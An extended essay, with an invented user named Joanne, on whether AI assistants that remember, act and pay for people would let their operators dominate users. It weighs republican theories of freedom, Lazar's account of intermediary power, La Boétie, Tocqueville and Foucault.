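# How a central AI assistant in everyday life could concentrate power

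## What an AI intermediary is and what it handles today

An AI assistant is software, built on a large language model, that a person consults and delegates tasks to in many parts of life. It answers questions, keeps information about the person between conversations and, in versions released in 2026, signs in to other services and acts there. The best known is ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people used each week in November 2026, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), an announcement by OpenAI, the American company that runs it. If one such system, or a handful, came to do this work for most people, whoever controlled it would stand between those people and much of what they read, buy, apply for and vote on. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much power that position would bring, and about whether anything would be wrong with it if the system served its users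 well.

An assistant's operator is whoever controls its model, standing instructions, stored memories and terms of use. This is usually a company, but it could be a state body. An intermediary is a person, firm or system that others must or choose to go through to deal with one another or with the world. Estate agents, newspapers, banks and search engines are all intermediaries, and people don't generally consider them sinister for that reason alone.

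Joanne, an invented user, is 46 and plans delivery routes for a freight company in Ohio that is about to close her depot. Over the autumn of 2026, she has her AI assistant look for jobs and draft the applications. Late one night she asks it about a flutter in her chest. When her washing machine breaks, she has the assistant find and buy a replacement. She also asks it to explain her ballot, which includes a school levy and a race between two judges she has never heard of. A few years earlier, she would have gone to a different person for each of these tasks.

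### Intermediary power

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar analyses the power that comes with an intermediary's position. He defines power over other people roughly as the ability to shape their prospects, options, beliefs and desires, whether or not that ability is ever used. This differs from power to do something, which is a person's own ability to get things done. An assistant can increase both. When it writes Joanne a decent cover letter in a minute, she has more power to find work, while the operator whose system picked the vacancies she saw has more power over her. Much of the disagreement about assistants is between people who focus on the power users gain and people who focus on the power operators gain over them.

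Lazar then distinguishes extrinsic power from intermediary power. Extrinsic power acts on people from outside, as when a law forbids something but people can still break it and take the penalty. Intermediary power works from inside a relationship by setting whether and how the parties can reach each other. His example is Meta's virtual world, Horizons. Meta could have made a rule against groping other people's avatars, but instead it gave each avatar a boundary that others cannot cross, which made groping impossible. Intermediary power can also act by omission. If Joanne's assistant leaves a vacancy off its list, nobody has forbidden her to apply, but she won't because she never hears of the job.

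Brokers, critics, matchmakers and bureaucrats have always had power of this kind. Lazar thinks algorithmic systems are new because they adapt to the individual, operate on the scale of a law, and can be changed at will by the person at the top, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he altered Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising political posts. A human broker can adapt to each client but can handle only so many, while law and language shape millions of people at once but can't be rewritten overnight.

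Lazar also cautions that the social results of such changes often differ from what the designers intended, and that operators have looser control over a language model than over a ranking formula. Anthropic, for instance, trained early versions of its Claude model on a list of written principles that overlapped and conflicted, which left the model to do most of the interpreting. In such cases, Lazar argues, the system exercises some power over users that its makers neither foresaw nor directed.

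His account is also limited to relations between people, so a judge who consults a risk score before granting bail is using an analytical tool, not an intermediary. An assistant can be either. Joanne's is a tool when it adds up her monthly bills, but it acts as an intermediary between her and other people when it summarizes what cardiologists have written about palpitations or sends her application to an employer.

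### Representatives and go-betweens

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) places intermediaries on three scales. The first runs from representatives, who act for a single party as a lawyer should, to go-betweens, who move back and forth among the parties as a matchmaker does. (Lazar's solo work uses "go-between" for any intermediary.) The second measures whose interests the intermediary advances and how much value it keeps for itself. The third measures how far it determines what the parties can do within their relationship. An online marketplace that ranks sellers and blocks buyers from exchanging phone numbers with them determines far more than a neutral channel that carries whatever people send.

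The three scales are independent. A lawyer who pads her bills is still a representative, and an honest matchmaker, though a go-between, can serve both families well. Kapoor and colleagues judge that today's big platforms sit at the worrying end of all three scales, because they are go-betweens, serve themselves, and shape nearly everything about the dealings they host. The three researchers expect assistants to inherit that position by default, as what they call "platform agents", because the platform companies already have the users and the data, have spent billions that they must earn back, and can buy or undercut newcomers. They based this forecast, made in 2025 with American companies in mind, on incentives rather than on measurements of how assistants behave.

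OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a representative. When it introduced its agents in September 2026, chief executive Sam Altman told developers that they could delegate to one as they would to a chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. But ChatGPT's dealings with shops look more like a go-between's. OpenAI advises businesses to claim their listing in ChatGPT and upload feeds of current prices and stock, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. OpenAI took no cut of purchases when its payment service opened, though the service could earn money later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*, which cites CNBC. ChatGPT could therefore move a long way on the second scale, value kept, without any change on Joanne's screen.

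### Remembering, acting and vouching

Joanne's assistant does three jobs that separate intermediaries used to do. It keeps a record of her, as her doctor does. It advises her on decisions or carries them out, as a broker does. It describes her or vouches for her to others, as a recruiter does to employers or a bank does to a landlord. By the end of 2026, products on sale did all three, though to very different degrees.

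Record-keeping was furthest along. Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would use "personal context" from what is on a person's phone. In 2025 Kapoor and colleagues noted that ChatGPT drew on all of a user's past conversations and that Google's Gemini could take in a user's search history. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini consult a user's Gmail and photos. Finance came next, with OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). On 15 May the company began letting American subscribers to its Pro plan connect their financial accounts, and on 25 June it extended this to the cheaper Plus plan. Many people were already asking ChatGPT about their finances. The Japanese edition of the announcement, *ChatGPT の新しい家計・資産管理機能* (2026), puts the number who use ChatGPT for budgeting, investment questions and financial planning at over 200 million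 a month.

Acting on a user's behalf is newer. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously on their own computer in the company's cloud. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that a dot has its own browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and signs in to websites with the user's saved passwords, which the system hides from the model. OpenAI designed dots to carry context between channels, so a user can start a task in ChatGPT and continue it in the workplace chat program Slack. When a dot has no task, it does what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which it reads through the connected apps for ways to be useful but cannot send or change anything. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) explains that users can also set rules for which actions a dot may take alone, which need approval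 and which it may never take.

At first, dots were an expensive product for professionals. Pro subscriptions started at $100 a month, and one analyst quoted by CBS News thought OpenAI was aiming dots at businesses and leaving everyday consumers to Meta, whose agent Muse had come out less than a month earlier. But about nine weeks later, on 2 December 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that it was opening dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and extending them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Its examples were household tasks. In one, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, it finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

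Companies have been most careful about letting assistants spend money. OpenAI tried a feature called Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 and soon turned away from it. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with Visa, and a Visa executive told Fortune (2026) that most people were comfortable letting an AI system help them shop, but that letting it buy things required a different level of trust. The resulting product, ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States who are 18 or over and hold an American-issued card. At launch it worked only in conversations with a dot.

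If Joanne pays for Pro, she could buy her washing machine through Wallet. She adds her card once. Her dot finds a machine and takes the purchase as far as payment. She then sees the shop, the item, the total and the card, and approves with her face or a fingerprint. Her card network issues a token, a stand-in for her card with its own number, security code and expiry date, and charges her real card without showing its details to the shop or the agent. The system keeps a record of what she authorised.

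OpenAI expects users over time "to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent", according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Instead of approving each purchase, users would set spending limits, categories of goods or periods of time, and approve everything within those bounds in advance. OpenAI gave no date for this change. Joanne, who today approves the purchase of a particular washing machine, might then approve household goods up to $800 until March and let the assistant choose the machine.

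Wallet also contains an early form of vouching. When software fills in a shop's checkout page, the shop has to work out whether a customer or a thief sent it. OpenAI therefore asks businesses to set their firewalls to recognise requests that its agents sign cryptographically. According to The Paypers, it is also working with fraud-prevention and payment firms so that their systems stop rejecting legitimate purchases. Visa's part in the June agreement included card credentials tied to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. The signature identifies the software and the fingerprint ties the purchase to the person, so the shop learns that a real cardholder is behind the order. This vouching covers a single payment and is much narrower than a reference to an employer. In Joanne's job search, the assistant only describes her,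 in letters that she can read before they go out.

Vouching works only if the other side accepts it, and some large companies do not. Steele notes that Amazon moved almost at once to block Meta's Muse from shopping on its site, and in the week of Wallet's launch United Airlines announced limits on agents' access to its digital platforms. Both companies are powerful intermediaries themselves, so their refusals show that other gatekeepers resist an assistant's operator, but not that customers have any power over it.

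### What changes when one system does all three

Each of these jobs is familiar, but when one system does them all, it can use what it learns in one job to do another. A recruiter who writes to employers on Joanne's behalf doesn't know about the flutter in her chest, but the assistant that drafts her letters may have her conversation about it in the same memory. This need not lead to anything improper. The system might rank night-shift jobs lower because of what she said about her heart, and that ranking might even be good for her. But she raised the subject to learn about her heart, and she would have no obvious way to find out that the information had been used in her job search.

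Combining these roles in one assistant also removes a check. When a doctor, a newspaper, a shop and a recruiter are separate, a person can compare what one tells her with what the others say. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people who leave everyday transactions to an agent have fewer and fewer chances to look into the options themselves, which gives the agent's owner more say over what they buy. Mistakes also become harder to notice. If the assistant has wrongly inferred that Joanne cannot drive, the error can affect the jobs it finds, the letters it writes and the advice it gives, so the three will agree with each other.

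These are arguments about structure, and nobody has yet measured how often such things happen. The same structure also makes the product worth having. An assistant that knows Joanne's budget, commute and health can find her a better job than one that knows only her CV. That is why Kapoor and colleagues expect narrow agents for email, groceries or investments to merge, from the user's point of view, into a single "digital concierge". Lazar calls this a universal intermediary, which stands between a person and nearly everything digital.

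### Two senses of concentration

People who say that assistants concentrate power may mean that more of one person's life runs through one system, or that more people come under one operator. Kapoor and colleagues use "concentration" only for the number of people under one company, and ultimately under its chief executive. They use "scope" for the range of a person's actions that an agent covers and "degree" for how much is at stake in them.

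How much of a person's life an assistant handles is separate from how many people its operator serves. If every household ran its own assistant on a home machine that no company could access, each assistant might handle a whole life, but no operator would have power over anybody. A search engine with billions of users, by contrast, handles one activity for a vast number of people. The risks also differ. An operator that handles Joanne's job search, health questions and money has a great deal of leverage over her, even if she is one of a thousand customers. An operator that only explains ballots has little leverage over any one voter, but if it explains them to half the country, a slight slant could decide a close election.

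In late 2026, most people who used ChatGPT asked it for information or advice and did not yet have it act for them. OpenAI offers dots only on paid plans, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, or about one in twelve of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users. Not everybody who has access to an agent will give it much to do.

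OpenAI has meant to go further for some time. Its plans became public through the American government's antitrust case against Google over search. The list of exhibits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) includes a document titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024, two years before dots reached Plus subscribers. The department posted it on 23 April 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* quotes it at length. OpenAI's planners wanted to build a "super assistant" that would know the individual user, be available wherever that user went, including through other companies' products such as Siri, and serve as the user's interface to the internet. They wrote that ChatGPT needed a search index and the ability to take actions on the web to become that interface.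 They named other chatbots as near-term competitors, and counted search engines, browsers and "even interactions with real people" as competitors in what they called the broader game.

OpenAI's strategy paper is better evidence of what the company wanted than of what it will achieve. The paper predates today's products, and OpenAI's methods for building two "moats" around ChatGPT are still redacted. OpenAI also warned in the paper that powerful incumbents would use their control of distribution to favour their own products, and it wanted large technology companies to open their search indexes to rival assistants. Still, OpenAI clearly wanted an assistant that could be used for everything and by as many people as possible, which covers both kinds of concentration.

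Suppose that Joanne is content with how her autumn went. She found a job, the flutter was harmless, the washing machine works and she voted. Some philosophers would still object, because the operator could have treated her differently and she had no means to stop it. Others worry that Joanne may decide a little less for herself each year and not mind. Still others worry about the few people who could direct the assistants of a whole electorate. Defenders of assistants reply that Joanne could never afford a lawyer, a recruiter and a financial adviser, and that she now has something like all of them, provided that the assistant serves her interests. Part of this dispute is about facts: whether she could take her history to a competitor without too much difficulty or expense, whether the operator could shift her choices without her noticing, and whether there will still be a competitor to go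 to. The rest is about how much her consent should count, given how little she knew about the arrangement when she agreed to it.

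## The view that unchecked power is wrong even when it is used kindly

The philosophers most likely to object to Joanne's autumn, even though she was content, call themselves republicans. The name is unrelated to the American party and comes from a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and starts from the difference between a free person and a slave. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit notes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans used the word *dominatio* for the slave's dependence on a master. Pettit, who has done more than anyone to revive the idea, thinks a person can be dominated even if no one ever treats her badly.

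### The kindly master

On a familiar view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody obstructs them. Pettit's counterexample is a slave whose kind master never interferes. By Berlin's measure the slave is free, but he can live much as he likes only while his master is willing to let him. Pettit also describes someone who flatters a bad-tempered spouse to avoid a scene. Nobody stops the slave or the flatterer from doing anything, yet both have to plan around another person's will.

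In *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), Pettit argues that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions: it can interfere, it can do so at will and with impunity, and the interference would affect certain choices the other is in a position to make. Domination therefore comes in degrees, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone can suffer it even if nobody has total power over them. Joanne is not a slave, but republicans need to show only that her assistant's operator meets the three conditions to some worrying extent.

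The first condition is narrow because Pettit counts as interference only a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. The operator interferes with Joanne if it deletes her stored history to push her onto a more expensive plan. If a software fault wipes the history, she loses it, but nobody has interfered with her. The assistant also doesn't interfere if it hides betting sites at her request and she can lift the block when she likes, since the restriction depends on her own will.

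An operator has this capacity. Overnight, it could close her account, alter what the assistant remembers about her, or instruct the assistant to list vacancies from paying employers first. Operators sometimes cut people off for their own reasons. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025), an article that applies Pettit's definition to advertising and social media algorithms, cites the case of Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. Hamilton grants that the decision may seem reasonable, but objects that a private company made it and that the people it affected had no way to hold the company to account.

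The second condition, impunity, is harder to establish. Courts, regulators, journalists and departing customers can punish an operator, but most of these checks depend on somebody noticing what the operator did. Joanne sees one list of vacancies and can't compare it with the list she would have seen before the instruction changed. Lazar points out that a law has to be public to work, because people can't follow a rule they have never heard of, whereas software that removes an option works just as well in secret.

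Republicans also disagree about what sort of check would be enough. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes three answers. For the political theorist Frank Lovett, power is arbitrary when nothing constrains it. In Pettit's early work, it is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it, and in his recent work, when those people don't control it. Each answer would call for a different reform in Joanne's case. A statute that fixed how assistants may rank jobs would largely satisfy Lovett, even if users had no say in it. The early Pettit would want an enforceable duty to serve her interests, and the later Pettit would want her and other users to share control over the rules. The paper raises objections to all three answers.

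Under the third condition, domination applies to particular choices. Joanne can walk into a shop and look at washing machines, so the operator has little power over which one she buys. It has more power over her job search, because it chooses which vacancies she sees. Its power over her grows with each task for which she stops checking other sources.

Republicans add that people under such power start to adapt to it before anyone uses it. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might spoil the surprise, and compares him to a slave flattering his master. The example fits Pettit's definition poorly, since no advertiser is trying to worsen the man's choices. A closer match would be Joanne deciding not to ask about her heart in case the operator lets employers learn of it. She would lose medical advice because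 of something the operator could do but might never do.

Pettit's remedy is "antipower", the ability to resist power. Societies can create it by protecting the weak against the resources of the powerful, by regulating how the powerful use those resources, or by giving the weak new resources. Hamilton wants systems to explain their recommendations and let users override them, and he wants public institutions that operate across borders because the companies do. For Joanne, antipower might mean a record of every change to her assistant's instructions and an outside body that could reverse the closure of her account.

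### Lazar's case that intermediaries govern

Lazar reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Pettit's idea of freedom. He argues that intermediaries often govern people, meaning that they decide, implement and enforce the norms of an institution or community. An operator governs in this sense when it decides what its assistant may claim on an applicant's behalf, because it sets terms on which job seekers and employers deal with each other. A company that shows Joanne an advertisement is not governing her, since it is only trying to influence her.

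He doesn't want to abolish this power, because people gain too much from these systems to give them up and users need protection from one another, which the intermediary is often best placed to provide. But he argues that good results alone don't justify governing anyone, and he asks what ends any such power serves, how its holders exercise it, and who has the authority to hold it.

An operator could pass one of these tests and fail the others. Even if it wants Joanne to find the best job, she still runs the risk that it will change its mind if no procedure binds it to that aim. For Lazar, a proper procedure would let the governed see and help shape the rules, apply those rules consistently, hold the rulers to account, and leave room for resistance when everything else fails. Good ends and good procedures may still not settle the question of authority, which Lazar thinks has to come from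 the governed community through democratic procedures. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it holds its position only because Facebook decided to create it. AI companies that announce they have aligned their models with human values are at best answering the question about ends.

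Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city where forbidden acts are impossible, to show why the question of authority can't be reduced to coercion. Its residents cannot steal or hit one another, so the designers never have to threaten or punish them. Theories about when citizens must obey the law barely apply here, because no one can disobey. But it would still be natural to ask what gave the designers the right to decide which acts to rule out.

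Democratic authorisation is a demanding standard for a company whose product helps people write cover letters. Lazar accepts that the standard should vary with the stakes, and that losing a Google account is far less serious than being conscripted. But he wrote before assistants were handling payments, and he expected the stakes to rise as systems came to mediate everything people do online. State regulation would help, but he doubts that a government can simply transfer its authority to a company, because the company's users live in many countries and most of them could not vote for that government.

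### Why neutrality is hard to keep

Liberals have traditionally tried to make power less offensive by having the state avoid taking sides between reasonable ideas of how to live. The state sets outer limits and lets people do as they please within them. Lazar thinks this is much harder for an intermediary, because its designers have to decide what to make possible, what to make easy and what to put first, as well as what to forbid. A government can leave an activity alone without endorsing it, but nothing happens on a platform unless someone has built the means, so the designers share some responsibility for what follows. Lazar also says that when platforms do take a hands-off approach, the result is invariably toxic.

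In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a reply to Lazar, Jørgensen (2023) finds this too strong. Twitter let its users type almost anything into a box, and it would be unfair to say that the company endorsed every sentence they wrote. Jørgensen also thinks that Lazar makes law look more neutral than it is. Some options, like marrying or holding credit, exist only because social rules create them, and a state can deny them to people without forbidding anything. She notes that American women were not eligible for credit in their own names until 1974.

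Her point about the text box applies less well to an assistant, which writes the sentences itself. When Joanne asks about the two judges, the assistant has to choose which rulings to mention and which judge to describe first. An operator could tell it to refuse all questions about elections, but this would also affect voters, probably most of all those with the least time to read anything else. Jørgensen seems to be right about the comparison with law. If so, the operator has an old kind of power, and arguments against unjust laws and marriages apply to it too.

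### Personal advisers and the liberalism of fear

An operator might respond to these concerns by building an assistant that takes its values from the user. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes a personalised adviser that reasons with its user. It would confront her with gaps between what she says she values, what she hopes to value and what she does, and she would take part in the deliberation and the decision. Lang intends this to keep her values from being hijacked.

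Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, judges the proposal by what the political theorist Judith Shklar called the liberalism of fear. On this view, politics should prevent the worst abuses before it pursues the greatest good. Queloz fears that somebody could use such advisers to manipulate people who have much less power. Even a sincere conversation between user and adviser would be unequal. If Joanne said that she no longer wanted to work in freight, the adviser could reply that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's mood was an outlier. The adviser might be wrong, but its perfect memory would make it hard for her to argue.

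Queloz also worries that personal advice can lead people to treat injustices as projects for self-improvement. Joanne needs a job because her company is closing a depot. An assistant will help her rewrite her CV, which is useful, but it may never suggest that she and her colleagues contest the closure together.

He therefore proposes three political constraints. Preventing domination should take priority over helping people fulfil their aspirations. The public should be able to contest the norms that advisers follow. And designers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised, so that an adviser doesn't treat Joanne's duties as a citizen as a matter of taste.

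Lang's reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), accepts the first constraint and supports the second, with reservations about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. It rejects the third, because an adviser that pushed civic beliefs on its user would no longer be personalised. Lang isn't troubled by the 132 occasions, arguing that if thirty friends and relatives all told Joanne that her mood was out of character, she ought to find that hard to dismiss. This is a fair point about evidence, but it assumes that the record is accurate and that nobody has selected from it. Thirty friends are also less likely to all be wrong than one database is.

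Lang responds to the worry about manipulation by saying that his adviser would take in information only from the user, so outsiders would have almost no way to steer it. He says that getting companies or states to follow that design, and verifying that they have, is a separate and tricky matter, but for a republican it is the main issue. The assistants on sale in late 2026 also look very different from Lang's adviser, since they connect to thousands of apps and take product data from shops.

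### Does power matter if nobody is likely to use it?

The most serious objection comes from two defenders of negative liberty, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. They agree that the slave is unfree but think they can explain this without the idea of domination. On their view, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to him. A slave may be able to insult his master or go to market, but he can't do the first and then the second if the master would lock him up for the insult. How much freedom he loses depends on how likely the master is to interfere. If the master is very unlikely to interfere whatever the slave does, the master's power hardly reduces the slave's freedom.

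Suppose that Joanne's operator means well but answers to nobody, and that the chance of its deliberately hiding a suitable job from her in a given year is 1 in 10,000. A rival operator answers to courts, auditors and its users, but it hires carelessly, and the chance that a corrupt employee hides a job from her is 1 in 100. On a simple probability measure, Joanne is freer with the first operator, because it is less likely to hide a job from her. Pettit would say that the first operator dominates her and that the second does so far less, if at all, because its corrupt employee can't act with impunity.

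Pettit replies that the probability measure makes freedom too easy to obtain. If a low risk of interference were enough, a slave could become freer just by charming his master. *Freedom*, an explainer from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), illustrates the reply with the wives of Mary Wollstonecraft's time, whom the law treated as their husbands' property. A wife who kept her husband happy might never face interference, but Pettit finds it absurd to call her free for that reason. He holds, in a line Hamilton quotes, that freedom requires "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence to themselves. Moen (2023) explains that, in its most demanding form, this means protection from interference however other people are disposed towards you.

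No society could provide that in full, because enough people acting together could always overpower one person. Partly for this reason, Lazar measures liberty by the risk of wrongful interference instead, though he shares many of the republicans' worries. He thinks removing every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable. He also thinks republicans use one word for several complaints. In his view, an operator with unchecked power over Joanne puts her at some risk, perhaps a small one, stands above her in a hierarchy, and decides matters that she and other users should decide together. The second and third complaints remain however low the risk falls, so someone can agree with Carter and Kramer about freedom and still object to the operator.

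The risk may be larger than the operator's present character suggests. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the company changes hands or direction, and a 1 in 20 chance that its new managers would then hide jobs from people like Joanne. Together these add a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the original figure. Carter and Kramer can count this added risk without changing their theory, but it also gives them a reason to want checks on an operator that is behaving well.

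An individual's risk also doesn't show how harms are spread across a population. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users faces the original 1 in 10,000 risk, an average of 120,000 people will be affected each year. If the cases are unconnected, about that many people will be harmed every year, and some of them will probably complain. If the cases all depend on a single instruction, thousands of years may pass without harm before the operator interferes with everyone at once. Joanne's risk is the same in both cases, but one decision could swing an election only in the second.

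### Systems, markets and the right to leave

So far the operator has been someone who decides how the assistant behaves. But much of what an assistant does follows from training that nobody fully controls, or from commercial pressure that no single company created. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), who or what can dominate is one of the questions on which theorists differ most. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, argue that an algorithm has no will and so cannot be a dominating agent, and that automated rules might even spare people the moods and prejudices of officials. But they add that the people subject to the system must be able to contest its decisions, or it may simply pass on the will of those who built it. The same applies to an assistant. If the model ranks night-shift jobs lower for reasons nobody chose, the operator has not interfered,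 but once the operator learns of the pattern, it can decide whether to keep it.

Markets are a harder case. Five operators might all charge employers for prominence because any one that stopped would go out of business. None of them could change the practice alone, so it is hard to say that any of them imposes it on Joanne at will. Jørgensen, drawing on feminist philosophers such as Iris Marion Young, would say that the arrangement can still be unjust, since it restricts what people can do without giving them a say in it. That is plausible, but it differs from Pettit's complaint, and the remedy would be a rule for the whole industry.

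Competition may also free people. Lovett includes dependence in his definition of domination and measures it by how hard it is to leave. If Joanne could move to an equally good assistant in an afternoon, her operator would have little power to treat her badly. The political theorist Robert Taylor goes further, arguing that republicans have relied too much on giving people a voice and too little on competition, with public help for those who need it to leave. His argument fits the case of the kindly master, because a slave who could leave for another livelihood, with the law's protection, would no longer be a slave. How easily users can leave an assistant is an empirical question. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie would also have asked why they so seldom try.

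Lazar doubts that even easy exit would justify an operator's power. Being able to choose between two badly run assistants doesn't give either operator the right to govern. If one operator is responsible and another is not, the second can say that its users could have left, even though it provided none of the safeguards that made leaving attractive. Equals also don't settle the rules they live under on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Lazar wants people to be able to resist an operator's rule without leaving, and warns that easy exit can hinder good governance as well as bad, because governing effectively takes some central authority.

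These objections don't all apply equally to both arguments, because Lovett and Taylor ask whether Joanne is at the operator's mercy, while Lazar asks who may make rules for a community. Being able to switch assistants easily gives Joanne a lot of protection in her job search, provided she can tell when something has gone wrong. It protects her much less in the case of the school levy. If half the voters in her district keep using an assistant that slants its account of the levy, she will live with the result whether or not she has switched.

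## The view that people give up self-government for comfort

Republicans look mainly at what the powerful could do, but an older line of writers asks why the people under them go along with it. Étienne de La Boétie wrote the classic statement of this view, *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, around 1550, when he was a law student in Orléans and a hated salt tax had set off revolts in France. He points out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he can't spy on a million people or beat them unless some of them help him. Ten people might submit to one man out of fear, but La Boétie thinks fear can't explain why a million do. He concludes that a ruler has only the power his subjects give him, and would fall as soon as they stopped supporting him, even if no one attacked him.

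### Habit, diversions and a chain of people who profit

La Boétie gives three main reasons why people keep supporting a tyrant. The first is habit. A conquered generation obeys because it has to, but its children have never known anything else and take obedience to be natural. He compares such people to horses that fight the bit at first and later prance in their harness.

The second is diversion. When the city of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus set up brothels, taverns and public games there because he didn't want to sack the city or keep an army in it. He never had to use force against the inhabitants again. Roman emperors handed out wheat, wine and coins, and the crowds cheered without noticing that the emperors had taken the money from them.

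La Boétie calls the third reason the secret of domination. The ruler listens to five or six people, who share in his plunder. Six hundred more profit under them and find posts for six thousand others in the provinces and the treasury. The chain eventually extends to millions, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would gain from liberty. Those closest to the ruler give up the most for their place, because they have to guess what he wants before he asks for it, while a farmer only has to do as he is told.

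Each of these has some counterpart with an assistant. A child who gets one at twelve may never learn what looking for work is like without it. As with the emperor's coins, much of what makes Joanne's assistant useful to her is information she gave it. The shops that upload their prices to ChatGPT and the makers of the 4,000 apps that a dot can connect to have reason to want their customers to keep using the assistant, and to guess what OpenAI will reward.

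But La Boétie was puzzled because subjects got so little from a tyrant who took their crops, their homes and their sons. Joanne got a job, which explains why she keeps using her assistant. La Boétie's remedy also assumes that people lose nothing by refusing to serve. He writes that he wouldn't urge them to recover their freedom if it required any sacrifice, and Joanne would have lost a good deal by giving up her assistant halfway through a job search.

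A short passage near the start of the *Discourse* fits her case better. It describes people who find a brave and careful protector, get used to obeying him, and grant him special powers. La Boétie thinks this is unwise even if the man is good, because they have moved him from a position where he did good to one where he can do harm. Republicans have a similar worry about the kindly master, but in this case the people have made him their master.

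### Tocqueville's mild guardian

Nearly three centuries later, the French politician Alexis de Tocqueville returned from a long visit to the United States worried that modern nations might fall under the sort of oppression known in the ancient world. After five more years of thought, he was just as worried, but now about a kind of despotism with no precedent, which he compares with Roman rule in *Democracy in America*. A Roman emperor could take a man's property or life on a whim, but he did this to relatively few people and had little control over the daily lives of the rest. No ancient ruler tried to direct every subject personally, and any who had tried would have been hindered by differences of rank and a lack of information and administrative machinery.

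Tocqueville expected a democratic despotism to be much gentler than earlier despotisms and to reach much further into people's lives. It would see to their security, pleasures, work and inheritances, and it would work for their happiness, but it alone would decide what that happiness was. He calls this a "tutelary power", meaning one like a guardian's power over a ward. He says it would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would instead keep them in childhood permanently. Later writers have called this soft despotism.

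He thinks people would accept such a guardian because equality leaves them isolated. In an aristocratic society, everyone has ties to people above and below them who will come to their aid. Equals, who lack these ties, withdraw into circles of family and friends, where they are independent but weak and can turn only to the central power for help. He also thinks people want both to be led and to remain free, and that electing their guardians lets them feel they are doing both.

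Tocqueville argues that people gradually lose the habit of using their own will when they face daily interference in minor matters, because no single instance is worth resisting, whereas orders on great matters are rare and people notice them. He doubts that people who have given up governing themselves in small matters could still choose a good government. His argument is psychological, and he offers little evidence for it. The effect could also run the other way, since someone who no longer has to spend a Saturday comparing washing machines might go to a meeting about the school levy.

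An operator can't tax Joanne or put her in prison, as a state can. But Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, argues that Tocqueville found the same kind of dependence in the market and in public opinion. A servant in an aristocratic house obeyed a particular master, whose family had duties towards him. A factory worker can leave any given employer but always needs one, and none of them owes him anything beyond his wages. People depend on public opinion in a similar way. Those who think themselves as good as anybody won't take another person's word for something, but they give way to what everybody believes.

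Halikias doesn't discuss AI, but his account of opinion suggests why people might easily defer to an assistant. Joanne would probably resent her brother-in-law telling her how to vote on the levy, but she may accept her assistant's answer more readily because it seems to come from nobody in particular. That impression is partly misleading, because an assistant, unlike public opinion, has an operator who can change its instructions. Tocqueville thought an elected guardian "infinitely preferable" to one who answers to nobody, and Joanne can't vote on who runs her assistant.

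### Foucault's shepherd

Tocqueville says little about how a guardian would get to know each person. The French philosopher Michel Foucault took up this question in lectures in 1978 and in his essay "The Subject and Power" (1982), where he described "pastoral power". This is the power of a shepherd, who looks after a flock and each animal in it throughout its life, rather than that of a king, who rules a territory. A Christian pastor aims to save every soul in his care. He can't guide a soul without knowing what is in it, so each person has to examine their conscience and tell the pastor what they find.

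The model for this is confession, in which one person tells the truth about himself and another interprets it, judges it, consoles him and says what he should do next. Even a kind listener gains power over the speaker from what he learns. Foucault thought that modern states and professions had taken over this form of power and replaced salvation with health and security.

He also contrasted Christian guidance with the older Greek and Roman kind, in which a person in trouble might choose to consult a philosopher for a while and learn to examine himself so that he could become his own master. A monk examined himself in order to go on obeying, and each examination tied him more closely to the person directing him.

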